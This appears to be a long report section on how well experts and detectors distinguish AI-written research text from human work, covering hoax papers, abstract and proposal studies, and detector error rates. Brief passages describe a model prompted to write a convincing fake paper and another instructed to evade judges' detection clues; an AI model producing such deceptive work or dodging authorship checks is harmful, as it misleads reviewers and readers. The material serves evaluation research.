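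*Equivalence tests and sample size* advises researchers to set the margin before collecting data. Otherwise, someone who saw that the judges scored 57% could decide that anything under 65% counts as guessing. The right margin depends on how the result will be used, because a small advantage on one abstract can add up over several. An accuracy of 55% on one abstract corresponds to a d′ of 0.25. If a judge read 16 abstracts from the same source, and each gave her separate evidence, her d′ would rise to 1 and she would identify the source correctly about 69% of the time. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter in practice. With 10,000 judgements, 51% correct is significantly above chance, but few people would consider the difference important.

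All these numbers hold only if the judgements are independent, and they usually aren't if the same few people make them. A judge who believes that AI never makes spelling mistakes may get a whole batch wrong for that one reason. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge. If four judges make 20 judgements each and ρ is 0.2, their 80 judgements give about as much information as 17 independent ones. A similar problem arises if every judge reads the same five AI papers, since more opinions on those five reveal little about how the judges would do on a sixth.

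Repeated passes are also weaker evidence when they aren't independent. If a weak system has a 60% chance of passing each time, independently, and a capable one has a 90% chance, ten passes multiply the odds that the system is capable by about 58. But if 60% of judges skim and pass everything, and the rest always catch weak work, a weak system has a 60% chance of getting all ten papers past one judge. Ten passes from that judge then multiply the odds by at most 1.67.

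### Nonsense that passed

An experimenter can estimate how often weak work passes by giving the judges work known to be weak, as a positive control. Two famous hoaxes accidentally served as such controls for real publishing.

In 2005, three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that generates fake computer science papers. According to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, it uses a hand-written grammar, and its aim is "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". It slots jargon into sentence templates and adds realistic-looking graphs and citations, but it cannot do research. The students submitted two papers to a 2005 conference notorious for spamming researchers, and one was accepted.

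That acceptance is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because perhaps nobody had judged the paper. MIT CSAIL later recounted that the conference accepted it as "non-reviewed", and an organiser quoted by Financial Cryptography (2005) explained that the reviewers hadn't yet given their feedback.

Later cases are harder to excuse. In 2008, someone using the name Herbert Schlangemann got a SCIgen paper accepted at a conference in Wuhan that the engineering organisation IEEE co-sponsored. The official review repeated the paper's meaningless claims, praised its insight and recommended clearer transitions. The organisers invited the fictional author to chair a session.

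The computer scientist Cyril Labbé then found more than 120 SCIgen papers in conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. One set out to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". IEEE had published over 100 of them and Springer 16, as Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers* reported in 2014. Springer confirmed that its proceedings were peer reviewed, while IEEE wouldn't say whether the conferences were supposed to review their submissions. In 2021, Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac reported 243 such papers from 19 publishers in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*. The publishers had retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but still offered the other 197 without a warning.

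These papers were easy to tell from real ones. Labbé caught them by searching for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary, and one of the program's creators told VICE News that anyone in computer science should see through them after a few paragraphs. Probably nobody competent read them carefully.

The counts don't give the pass rate that the odds formula needs, because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences rejected. Cabanac and Labbé estimate that there are 75 per million papers published in the field, but that doesn't show how often submitted nonsense gets accepted. A 2013 sting by the journalist John Bohannon comes closer to measuring this. He sent a paper with grave, deliberate errors to 304 open-access publishers, and 157 journals accepted it. If that is how often bad papers get through, an acceptance from such a journal less than doubles the odds that a paper is sound, though a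 better venue could be far stricter.

The Sokal hoax tested a different kind of judge, the editors of a cultural studies journal. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text* arguing that quantum gravity had progressive political implications, then revealed that it was a parody. He explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wrote it so that any competent physicist, or even an undergraduate physics major, would recognise the spoof. The editors didn't consult a physicist. Sokal was able to do research, but the article contained none, so its acceptance couldn't show that the work was good.

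The editors had other reasons to publish. Ross, who co-edited the journal, replied that the journal was not peer reviewed, and that the editors had accepted the article with a good deal of hesitation, as the work of a progressive physicist. In *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses in Lingua Franca, the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller allowed for two explanations. The editors may have been unable to tell a parody from an argument, or they may have wanted a physicist on their side so badly that they printed something they thought was "hokey". Only the first explanation would mean that they could not tell the difference. Sokal called the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" and later wrote that it proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

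Another contributor to the same issue, the sociologist Steven Fuller, admitted that he didn't detect the ruse at first. He noticed that something was wrong, but assumed the author was a physicist who didn't know the history of his own field. Judges of AI papers could just as easily attribute a machine's odd reasoning to a human author's bad education.

In the same collection, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel argued that Social Text had no excuse for publishing the article, because all its faults were visible in the text. They contrasted this with a report of an experiment, where a referee generally can't verify what the author did and has to trust the report. Many AI-written papers report experiments, so even a careful reader could approve a bad one.

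SCIgen and Sokal show that some judges pass nonsense, but researchers still need to test the judges in their own study. The best way is to mix the control papers in with the rest. If the judges catch all ten bad papers, their true pass rate for bad work could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so a pass might multiply the odds that the AI's paper is good by only 3.5. If they catch all of 30 bad papers, the limit falls to about 10% and the multiplier rises to about 9.

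The controls also have to be hard enough to detect, because judges who catch SCIgen papers might still miss a fluent paper with a fatal flaw. Such papers are now easy to make. For *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a blogger at the University of Virginia got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a machine learning paper with a theorem, professional figures and 35 real references. The paper claims to recover how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity, which contain no such information. The blogger thought a reader would need to know both deep learning and genomics to notice the flaw.

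When asked for a detailed review in a new chat, the same model gave the fake paper 2 out of 10. It explained why the biology was wrong and found errors in the proof and a dead link to the code. This is encouraging, but it was only one paper, and the blogger didn't report testing the model on a genuine paper, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected that too.

### What a strong judge adds

Turing's defenders have long accepted that passing his test doesn't prove intelligence. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that a pass is good inductive evidence, which later evidence could overturn. Stalker replied that a better explanation for a pass was that the machine was merely following a computational procedure. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes some people who think language models have passed and so show signs of intelligence, some who think they have passed but aren't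 intelligent, and some who think they haven't passed. A forecaster can leave much of this debate aside, because a machine that reliably makes discoveries is capable of research even if it is following a procedure.

Shieber offers a stronger defence, using the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, a verifier asks random questions that a bluffer can answer only by luck. A bluffer with a 50% chance on each of 20 questions has about a one in a million chance of answering them all correctly.

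Shieber applies this to conversation. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible lines of questioning. The judge picks k lines at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to at least three quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

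Shieber uses this against a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined an unintelligent machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible point in an hour's conversation. Such a machine is logically possible, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. He generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits. Even then, a machine as large as the universe would run out of stored replies after about 140 words of English, or less than a minute of talk. A system that has only memorised answers would therefore soon fail if the judge can ask anything.

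The bound accounts for unlucky selections but not for mistakes by the judge. If a machine responds sensibly only 40% of the time, which is below Shieber's threshold, but the judge accepts 60% of its bad answers, it will seem sensible 76% of the time and tend to pass. Asking more questions then makes the wrong verdict more likely. The judge therefore has to be good at recognising bad answers, which in research requires expertise and time, and often the means to check a calculation or rerun the code.

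The judge should also choose the questions. Shieber's formula assumes independent random draws, but he notes that a judge who builds each test on the machine's earlier behaviour may make far fewer errors. For example, a physicist who gets a vague answer about measurement error can ask three more questions on that topic. With a finished manuscript, the system or its developers have already chosen the topic and may have picked the best of many papers.

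Shieber compares such arrangements to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics that the machine handles well. The transcript looks convincing to outsiders, who can't tell how the questioner chose the topics or be sure that the machine worked alone. Block describes a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays at grandmaster level on both boards without understanding chess. A system that gets unreported help from a human scientist could impress a referee in the same way.

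If a study avoids these problems, a pass can be strong evidence. Suppose two experts question the system separately, on problems they chose themselves, and each would pass a weak system 5% of the time and a capable one 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two passes multiply the odds that the system is capable by 324, which raises a 20% probability to about 99%. If both experts would believe the same invented experiment, the second pass adds very little evidence.

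## Controlled studies of papers, abstracts and proposals

Most controlled studies of research text test whether a language model can write about research the way scientists do, not whether it can do research. The experimenters had a model write new abstracts or introductions for published papers, then asked experts to identify the model's versions. Scientists had already chosen the questions, run the studies and found the answers.

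In a few other studies the model invented its results, so there was no research behind the text. Few studies have experts judge findings that an AI system actually produced. The accuracy figures, which range from 36% to 90%, do not show these differences.

### The first studies of abstracts

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, gave ChatGPT the titles and journals of 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals and asked it to write an abstract for each. ChatGPT couldn't look up the papers, so it made up plausible data, with large groups of patients for common diseases and small ones for rare diseases.

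Four members of the research team, all used to reading abstracts, judged 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated. They caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%), which gives a d′ of about 1.5. They answered "generated" for only 41 of the 100 abstracts, although half were generated, so if anything they leaned towards answering "real". Gao and colleagues, however, took the false alarms as a sign that the reviewers were highly sceptical.

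The reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as superficial and vague. An abstract generated from only a title is almost bound to be vague, and the team always used ChatGPT's first attempt, so the result probably understates what ChatGPT could do. Even so, the reviewers mistook 16 of the fakes, all describing studies that never took place, for real abstracts.

In another 2023 study, *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, a ChatGPT-based program wrote abstracts for 30 papers using their full text. Eight experts, who didn't know which abstracts were the program's, gave them an average of 4.7 out of 10 for quality and the originals 8.1. The gap was more than four points for abstracts without subheadings but minimal for those with four subheadings, so a fixed format apparently removed most of the difference in rated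 quality.

For *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, Casal and Kessler (2023) recruited 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. Each read four abstracts from a pool of eight, half of them by ChatGPT. The reviewers correctly identified whether an abstract was by ChatGPT or a human only 38.9% of the time.

Participants had seven possible answers, from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", with "not sure" in the middle, so a random pick would be on the correct side three times in seven, or 43% of the time. If "not sure" counted as a wrong answer, 38.9% is roughly what guessing would give, even though it is below 50%. The figure also combines the AI and human abstracts, so it can't be converted into a d′. With only eight texts in the pool, a couple of unusual ones could have changed the result a lot.

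*The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 reviewers for human-computer interaction conferences. Each reviewer saw three versions of two abstracts: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and a version that Gemini had developed further using the paper's introduction and conclusion. The AI versions were about 150 words long. The reviewers rated how much AI had been involved in each version, from 0 to 10.

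The originals averaged 4.4, the developed versions 5.1 and the paraphrases 2.7. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a rough d′ of 0.2 for the developed versions and −0.6 for the paraphrases. A scientist's abstract seemed more human after a machine had rewritten it, though in a direct comparison the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Authorship tests since 2025

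*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of whether people can recognise AI content, lists three recent studies of academic text. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) gave 63 university lecturers excerpts that resembled German theses and other academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 36% and a d′ of about 0.5. Stadler and colleagues (2025) reported that eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI research abstracts from human ones.

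In Jain (2026), 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words and correctly judged whether a human or AI wrote them 54% of the time. If the surgeons favoured neither answer, their d′ was 0.2. Manuscripts offer much more evidence than abstracts, so either the surgeons missed most of it or these manuscripts contained unusually little. It is hard to say more because Ramos doesn't list the models that wrote the texts in these three studies.

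In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with a background in machine learning whether abstracts were the human original, a model's edit of the original, or the model's own summary of the full paper. The participants got 35 of 98 judgements right, or 36%, where guessing would give 33%.

These readers rarely thought that a model had written a whole abstract. They gave that answer for 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had fully written and for 3 of the 32 originals, so d′ is about zero. If "edited by a model" also counts as a detection, their results are slightly worse, because they suspected AI in 18 of the 32 originals but only 13 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

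The model in this study was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs on ordinary hardware and that nobody would consider a competent machine learning researcher. It could still write abstracts that passed with people who know the field, because the papers it summarised already contained the research. Llama is the weak system in the odds calculation, and since it passed, a pass by a stronger model would be very little evidence of research ability.

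For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write papers on language processing around experiments that nobody had run. Three PhD candidates in computer science then judged 25 tables of results from these papers and 25 from real ones, without the surrounding text. The reported AUC (area under the curve) was 0.66, which means that a candidate given one invented table and one real one would find the invented one more suspicious about 66% of the time. The equivalent d′ is about 0.6. The tables did contain better clues, since software that compared the numbers with the headings around them, among other things, reached an AUC of 0.99 on whole papers.

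The best human result comes from a study of article introductions. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, took published applied linguistics papers, removed the introductions and had several models write new ones. The models also got a list of the works that the original introduction cited, with most of their abstracts. A student from outside the project judged 60 introductions by Claude Opus 4.8 and the 60 originals, which were typically 600 to 650 words long. The student got 108 of the 120 right and misjudged six of each kind, for a d′ of about 2.6.

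Sadallah and colleagues gave this reader, a student, a lot of help. They provided a guide to a standard account of introductions, in which authors describe the topic, point out a gap in earlier work and present their own study. They had already used this account to analyse the whole collection, and they gave the student a summary of how the AI and human introductions differed. For example, 28% of the human authors left out at least one of the three parts, while the models nearly always included all of them. The student cited structure as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and writing style for only 15.

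Claude's instructions for half of its introductions included the same account of the three parts. The student correctly identified all 30 of these as Claude's, but only 24 of the 30 written without it. Covering all three parts is hardly a fault, since teachers of academic writing use the same account to give novices feedback. The student had found a reliable sign of Claude's authorship that has little to do with the quality of the linguistics.

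The physics proposals are a closer test of research, because planning a project is part of doing one. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a graduate student or postdoc wrote a one-page plan for each of eight projects in their own line of work. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each wrote plans for the same projects. For each project, a human expert had written the title, background paragraph and goal that everyone started from, so the models didn't have to come up with the idea.

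The four physicists who judged the 32 plans had a d′ of about 1.4 as a group, but their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations or gave round numbers for every deadline. They took specific references and odd jargon, such as "donuts" and "blobs", as signs of a human author. They often disagreed about whether the same feature pointed to a human or an AI.

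Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, sorted all 32 plans correctly and reported using much the same clues. With the usual correction for perfect scores, their d′ is about 3.6. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 67% of the AI plans, fewer than the physicists did, but it never flagged a human one. Its d′ is about 2.0, so it was probably still a better judge than the physicists. With only eight human plans, though, one or two false alarms would have lowered these d′ values considerably.

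The judges also had the whole set of plans, four for each project, and could look for the odd one out. One physicist admitted to guessing "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". A referee who receives a single proposal can't make this comparison.

### How much the systematic review adds

Ramos covers 30 studies of text, images and voices and concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI content. Across the seven studies of academic texts and application statements, average accuracy, weighted by the number of judges, was 58%.

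This number is weak evidence about experts judging research. Only Stadler's reviewers and Jain's surgeons, 28 of the 178 judges, read research abstracts or manuscripts in their own field. More than two thirds of the weight comes from the German lecturers and from 60 trainee teachers, who judged essays written to look like the work of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time. The remaining judges read applicants' personal statements.

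The search may also have missed eligible studies. Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and found 22,541 records from 2025 and 2026. Ramos read titles and abstracts in order of relevance and stopped at 1,200 because the last 100 had contained no eligible study. If 3% of records were eligible, a run of 100 without one would still happen about one time in twenty, and 3% of the 21,341 unread records would be 640 studies. The real number is surely far smaller, because the database put the likeliest records first, but the stopping rule doesn't rule out dozens of missed studies.

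Ramos didn't calculate a pooled effect size because the studies were too different. That was sensible, but the 58% is also an average over very different tasks. It combines hits and false alarms in one figure, so it can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

Most of the samples were small, and 12 of the 30 studies had fewer than 25 judges. The review bases its margins of error on the number of judges and ignores how many items each one read. This produces a strange result for a study in which two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two judges, the margin of error extends down to about 33%, and Ramos doesn't count the study as statistically above chance. In another study, 17 members of a medical school's admissions committee judged personal statements with 56% accuracy, and averaging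 the two studies would hide this difference.

### What a tie in quality can mean

The four physicists scored the physics proposals from 1 to 5, giving the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The models may plan projects as well as young physicists do, but there are several other possible explanations for the similar scores.

One is imprecision. The scores of the eight human plans had a standard deviation of 0.59, so their average alone is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the three models.

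The average also depends on how hard the humans tried. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but a few weak human plans, including one that scored only 2.4, cancelled out this lead. The researchers report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI's advantage over it. Part of this is arithmetic, since the advantage is the AI score minus the human score, and the correlation would be strongly negative even if the AI scores hardly varied. It still shows that a different set of eight physicists, or the same eight with more time, could have produced a win for either side instead of a tie.

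Although the total scores were tied, the human plans scored higher for choosing suitable methods (3.72, against an average of about 3.46 for the models), while the AI plans scored slightly higher for clarity and for listing resources. Someone who cares mainly about whether a project will work might give the methods score more weight. Novelty was not scored, because a human had supplied every idea.

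Unlike the physicists, who scored the two groups about equally, the AI judges preferred the AI plans. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave almost the same scores. The researchers call this a pro-AI bias. They could be right, since these judges also recognised every AI plan and may simply like the style. But nobody carried out the 32 plans to see which worked, so the scores don't show whether the models overrated the AI plans or the physicists underrated them.

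Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, tested an AI system that proposes an idea for medical software, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. The system is built on models such as GPT-5. Ten researchers, each with more than five years' experience as a first author in the field, rated 20 papers on classifying diabetic eye disease from photographs. The system had produced five of the papers, and the other 15 came from three conferences, MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM. The team removed the original fonts and layouts and didn't tell the experts where each paper came from.

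On five-point scales, the AI papers scored about as well as the human ones for novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility, and a little lower for experimental thoroughness (3.44 against 3.68). These scores are much better evidence about research than a convincing abstract is, because no human had obtained the AI papers' results first.

This is still limited evidence, because ten opinions of five papers on one well-studied problem are little basis for predicting how the system would do on another. Wu and colleagues concede that the system's methods don't yet match the best existing ones, that it tested them only on predefined datasets, and that its code sometimes simplified a design that had become too complicated. None of the five scales measured whether the results were correct or whether the method beat its competitors, so a paper could tie on all five and still describe a method that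 isn't worth using.

The choice of human papers could have affected the comparison in either direction. Wu and colleagues favoured highly cited ones, which should set a high standard. But an expert may well have already read some of them, and would then know that a human wrote them. Other researchers took more care to avoid this. Casal and Kessler chose little-read journals and let reviewers skip any abstract they knew, and Akpinar and colleagues excluded two responses from readers who had recognised the paper.

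AI and human work can also tie in a rating study because the raters would give almost any fluent paper a middling score. Neither the physicists nor Wu's experts were given a plan or paper known to be bad as a positive control, so we can't tell how much lower they would have scored one.

### Why the results range from chance to 90%

The table ranks the authorship tests by d′. It leaves out Casal and Kessler's linguists and Stadler's reviewers because neither group has the pair of rates needed to calculate d′.

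| Study | Judges | Text | What the model had to work from | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | 33 machine learning readers | Abstracts, 150–200 words | The full paper | 36%, with three options | about 0 |
| Jain, in Ramos | 20 surgeons | Manuscripts, 2,500 words | Not listed | 54% | 0.2 if unbiased |
| Hadan and colleagues | 17 conference reviewers | Abstracts, about 150 words | Abstract, introduction and conclusion | Ratings only | about 0.2 |
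| Fiedler and Döpke, in Ramos | 63 lecturers | Thesis-like excerpts | Not listed | 57% of AI, 64% of human | 0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 PhD candidates | Tables of results | Abstracts of related papers | AUC of 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Physics proposals | 4 physicists | One-page plans | Title, background and goal | 79% of AI, 72% of human | 1.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 biomedical researchers | Abstracts | Title and journal | 68% of AI, 86% of human | 1.5 |
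| Sadallah and colleagues | 1 briefed student | Introductions, 600–650 words | The rest of the paper and its references | 90% of both | 2.6 |

The material the model had to work from explains the order of the table better than the date of the study or the length of the text. The 2026 studies are at both ends, and the longest texts are near the top, where judges did worst. Akpinar's and Hadan's models could copy specific details from a real paper, and judges almost never managed to identify their text. The physicists and Gao's reviewers judged text by models that had to generate the details, and they noticed vague claims, missing references and suspiciously tidy schedules.

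If this explanation is right, a model can look better on an authorship test because humans did more of the work. Giving it the finished paper makes it more likely to pass, but a pass is then hardly impressive. Anyone using such results in a forecast should therefore check the prompt before looking at the accuracy.

Sadallah's student is the exception. Claude was given nearly the whole paper, and the student still recognized its writing, probably in large part because of the briefing. The instructions to the model also mattered, since the student missed a fifth of the introductions that Claude wrote without advice on structure and none of those it wrote with advice. In the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT-based and original abstracts, a prescribed format instead hid most of the difference. The effect of a format may depend on whether human authors in the field follow it themselves. Medical researchers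 must use their journal's subheadings, while the linguists in Sadallah's collection arranged their introductions in dozens of different ways.

The human texts also account for some of the variation, because how they are chosen and prepared can raise or lower d′ without any change in the AI. Gao's real abstracts came from journals that print clinical trial registration numbers, and some reviewers looked for those. The physics team used ChatGPT to correct typing and grammar in every human plan, which removed an easy clue but also put a little machine writing into the human sample. Hadan and colleagues took their originals from the most-cited papers in the field, and their reviewers still thought that AI had been quite heavily involved.

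## How expertise, text length and incentives change the result

The studies of research text differ in too many ways to show how the judges' expertise, the length of the text or a cash prize affects the results. Experiments on news articles, stories and application essays are more useful here, because some of them changed one of these factors and kept the rest roughly the same.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

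Most studies of research text recruited experts in the subject, such as surgeons, rather than experts in how ChatGPT writes, such as copywriters who edit its drafts every day.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American, and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. Freelancers judged batches of 60 articles, half of them AI-written, and weren't told which of their answers were right. Four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five who often used models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% or 4% of the human ones, for a d′ above 3.

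The inexperienced judges were almost as confident as the practised ones (4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), so confidence is a poor way to choose judges. The inexperienced judges treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected humans to write with better grammar than AI, when the reverse is true. The practised judges knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

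Five people is a small sample, but their success wasn't just luck. Russell and colleagues noticed that one heavy AI user in their first group was nearly perfect, recruited four more people with similar habits, and found that all four also did well. Merely coming across AI text is probably not enough to learn to detect it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites evidence that seeing more AI text online doesn't improve detection and may make the text look more human.

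The practised judges went on to read 300 articles in all. Some were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro, and for the last batch the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the judges had described. The judges' majority vote was wrong about only one article, while individual judges were wrong about 28 on average. The vote did better because the judges looked for different things. One noticed that most of the early AI articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah, while another considered whether the quotations sounded natural. A third, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, identified only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to evade detection. Researchers who tested only this judge would have concluded that o1-pro was indistinguishable from a journalist.

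Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers. But the student who correctly judged 90% of the linguistics introductions had received a summary of how the AI and human versions differed. A briefing like this may partly replace years of practice.

Deep knowledge of a subject seems to help less. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking the best. Shown all five answers, 25 experts on Dennett identified his 51% of the time, although the researchers had predicted 80%.

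The experts' 51% is well above chance, since guessing among five answers gives only 20%. It corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which would give about 77% correct when choosing between two answers. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%. Ordinary participants stayed near 20%, although they could earn a $1 bonus for accuracy. Some acquaintance with philosophy therefore seems to have helped a lot, with specialising in Dennett adding very little. The experts' score may also overstate their ability, because mentions of a "Dave" and a "Jerry" gave away two of Dennett's answers.

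GPT-3 was not a competent philosopher, yet experts chose one of its answers over the real one about half the time. The answers were only 40 to 122 words long, so there was little room for an argument to go wrong.

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern. Students played a game in which they read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where the writing switched from a human to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Those who knew the genre well, whether recipes, fiction or news, scored no higher than the others. Of the factors in the exit survey, the best predictor of a student's score was whether they had read a guide to the model's typical errors.

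People who do the same job, assessing application essays, get very different results. *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the two physical therapy raters who reached 97% and 99%. The medical school committee reached 56%. In *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements*, four faculty members were right 75% of the time and improved with experience. GPT-4 wrote the AI statements in that study from real applicants' CVs, after the prompt had been revised several times. How much help the models got may explain part of the spread, as it seems to for research abstracts.

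The medical school study also shows how judges can do worse than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues report in *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025) that readers more often assumed a human had written an essay if they had scored it highly. The AI essays scored slightly higher on average, 5.02 against 4.67, so this habit misled readers, and it would mislead them more as models write better.

Something similar may have happened to 20 university language instructors in a study by Alkhofi, which Ramos includes in the systematic review. They had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations from English into Arabic, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. If they did equally badly on human translations, their d′ was about −1.2. They may have expected machine translations to be clumsy and attributed the smooth ones to humans. But the 28% could also come from a tendency to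 answer "human" regardless of the text.

### What detectors find that people miss

When human judges cannot tell AI text from human text, a detector can show whether there was a difference to find. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of four models. The passages covered six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels, but included no scientific writing. For the main comparison, they set each detector's cut-off where it worked best on these same passages, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new text.

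Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products in June 2026, at their default settings, on passages of about 500 words by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three models wrote passages either from a prompt of a few words or in the style of a particular author, given five samples of that author's work.

| Test | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range over genres and models | Human text flagged | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
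| | AI text missed | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | AI text missed, simple prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| | AI text missed, author's style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| | AI text missed, scientist's style | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The free detector flagged at least 31% of the human passages in every genre, so automated detectors aren't always reliable. The commercial ones were excellent except when the model imitated someone, and they did worst on imitations of scientists. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 scientific imitations. Scientists' writing may be easier to imitate because it is fairly uniform.

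Even on imitated science, Pangram caught three quarters of the AI passages and flagged none of the 165 human ones, for a d′ of about 3.4. Physicists judging research plans had a d′ of 1.4, and machine learning readers judging abstracts had a d′ of about zero. The texts were different, so comparing these scores doesn't show exactly how much the people missed. But the texts that people judged so badly probably contained some signs of their origin.

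Detectors also illustrate the trade-off between missing AI text and flagging human text. At a cut-off of 0.9, Pangram missed 1.6% to 3.8% of AI text, depending on the model, and flagged no human passages. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 reduced the misses to between 0.5% and 1.4%, but Pangram then flagged one human passage in a thousand. Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then comparing how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. Experimenters can evaluate human judges in the same way if the judges rate their confidence.

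General-purpose models now detect AI-written text about as well as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a fixed prompt, with no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a specialised detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. In 2024, GPT-4o was right about the prose only 55% of the time. An older study that used a language model as its judge may therefore have missed signs that a current model would find.

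Desai and colleagues also asked who came up with a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation), as distinct from who wrote the wording. This matters more for research, because a scientist may do an experiment herself and have a model write it up. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether the ideas were human or AI 97% of the time, and it recognised human ideas in AI prose 99% of the time. But the documents with AI ideas in human prose were all stories, and nobody has shown that a model can tell a machine's scientific hypothesis from a person's as easily.

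Blind quality ratings are also harder to run with an AI judge, because it can identify who wrote a paper even after the names are removed. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the names had been public. It also named at least one author for 46% of new papers on language processing.

### Longer texts

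A longer text should help any judge who gets some evidence from each sentence. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested this with text generated by GPT-2 in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). Raters guessed the source of a passage after seeing 16 tokens, then guessed again as they saw more, up to 192 tokens. University students who had first gone through ten examples improved as the text grew, and were right 71.4% of the time at the end. Paid crowd workers who hadn't seen the examples were right about half the time even with the whole passage, so more text apparently didn't help people who didn't know what to look for.

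When the students saw only a short excerpt, most of their mistakes were to take machine text for human. With longer excerpts, the number of these mistakes was closer to the number of human texts they took for machine. People with little evidence seem to assume that a human wrote the text, so short samples mainly lower the share of machine texts they identify correctly, which favours the AI.

For two of the three GPT-2 settings that Ippolito and colleagues tried, software trained on the model's text also improved with length, from 55% to about 81%. In the third, GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely next words. This text was the hardest for the students to recognise (64% correct) but the easiest for the software (88%), because the software could detect that common words appeared slightly too often. Tuning a model until people can't spot its text may therefore make the text easier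 for a program to spot.

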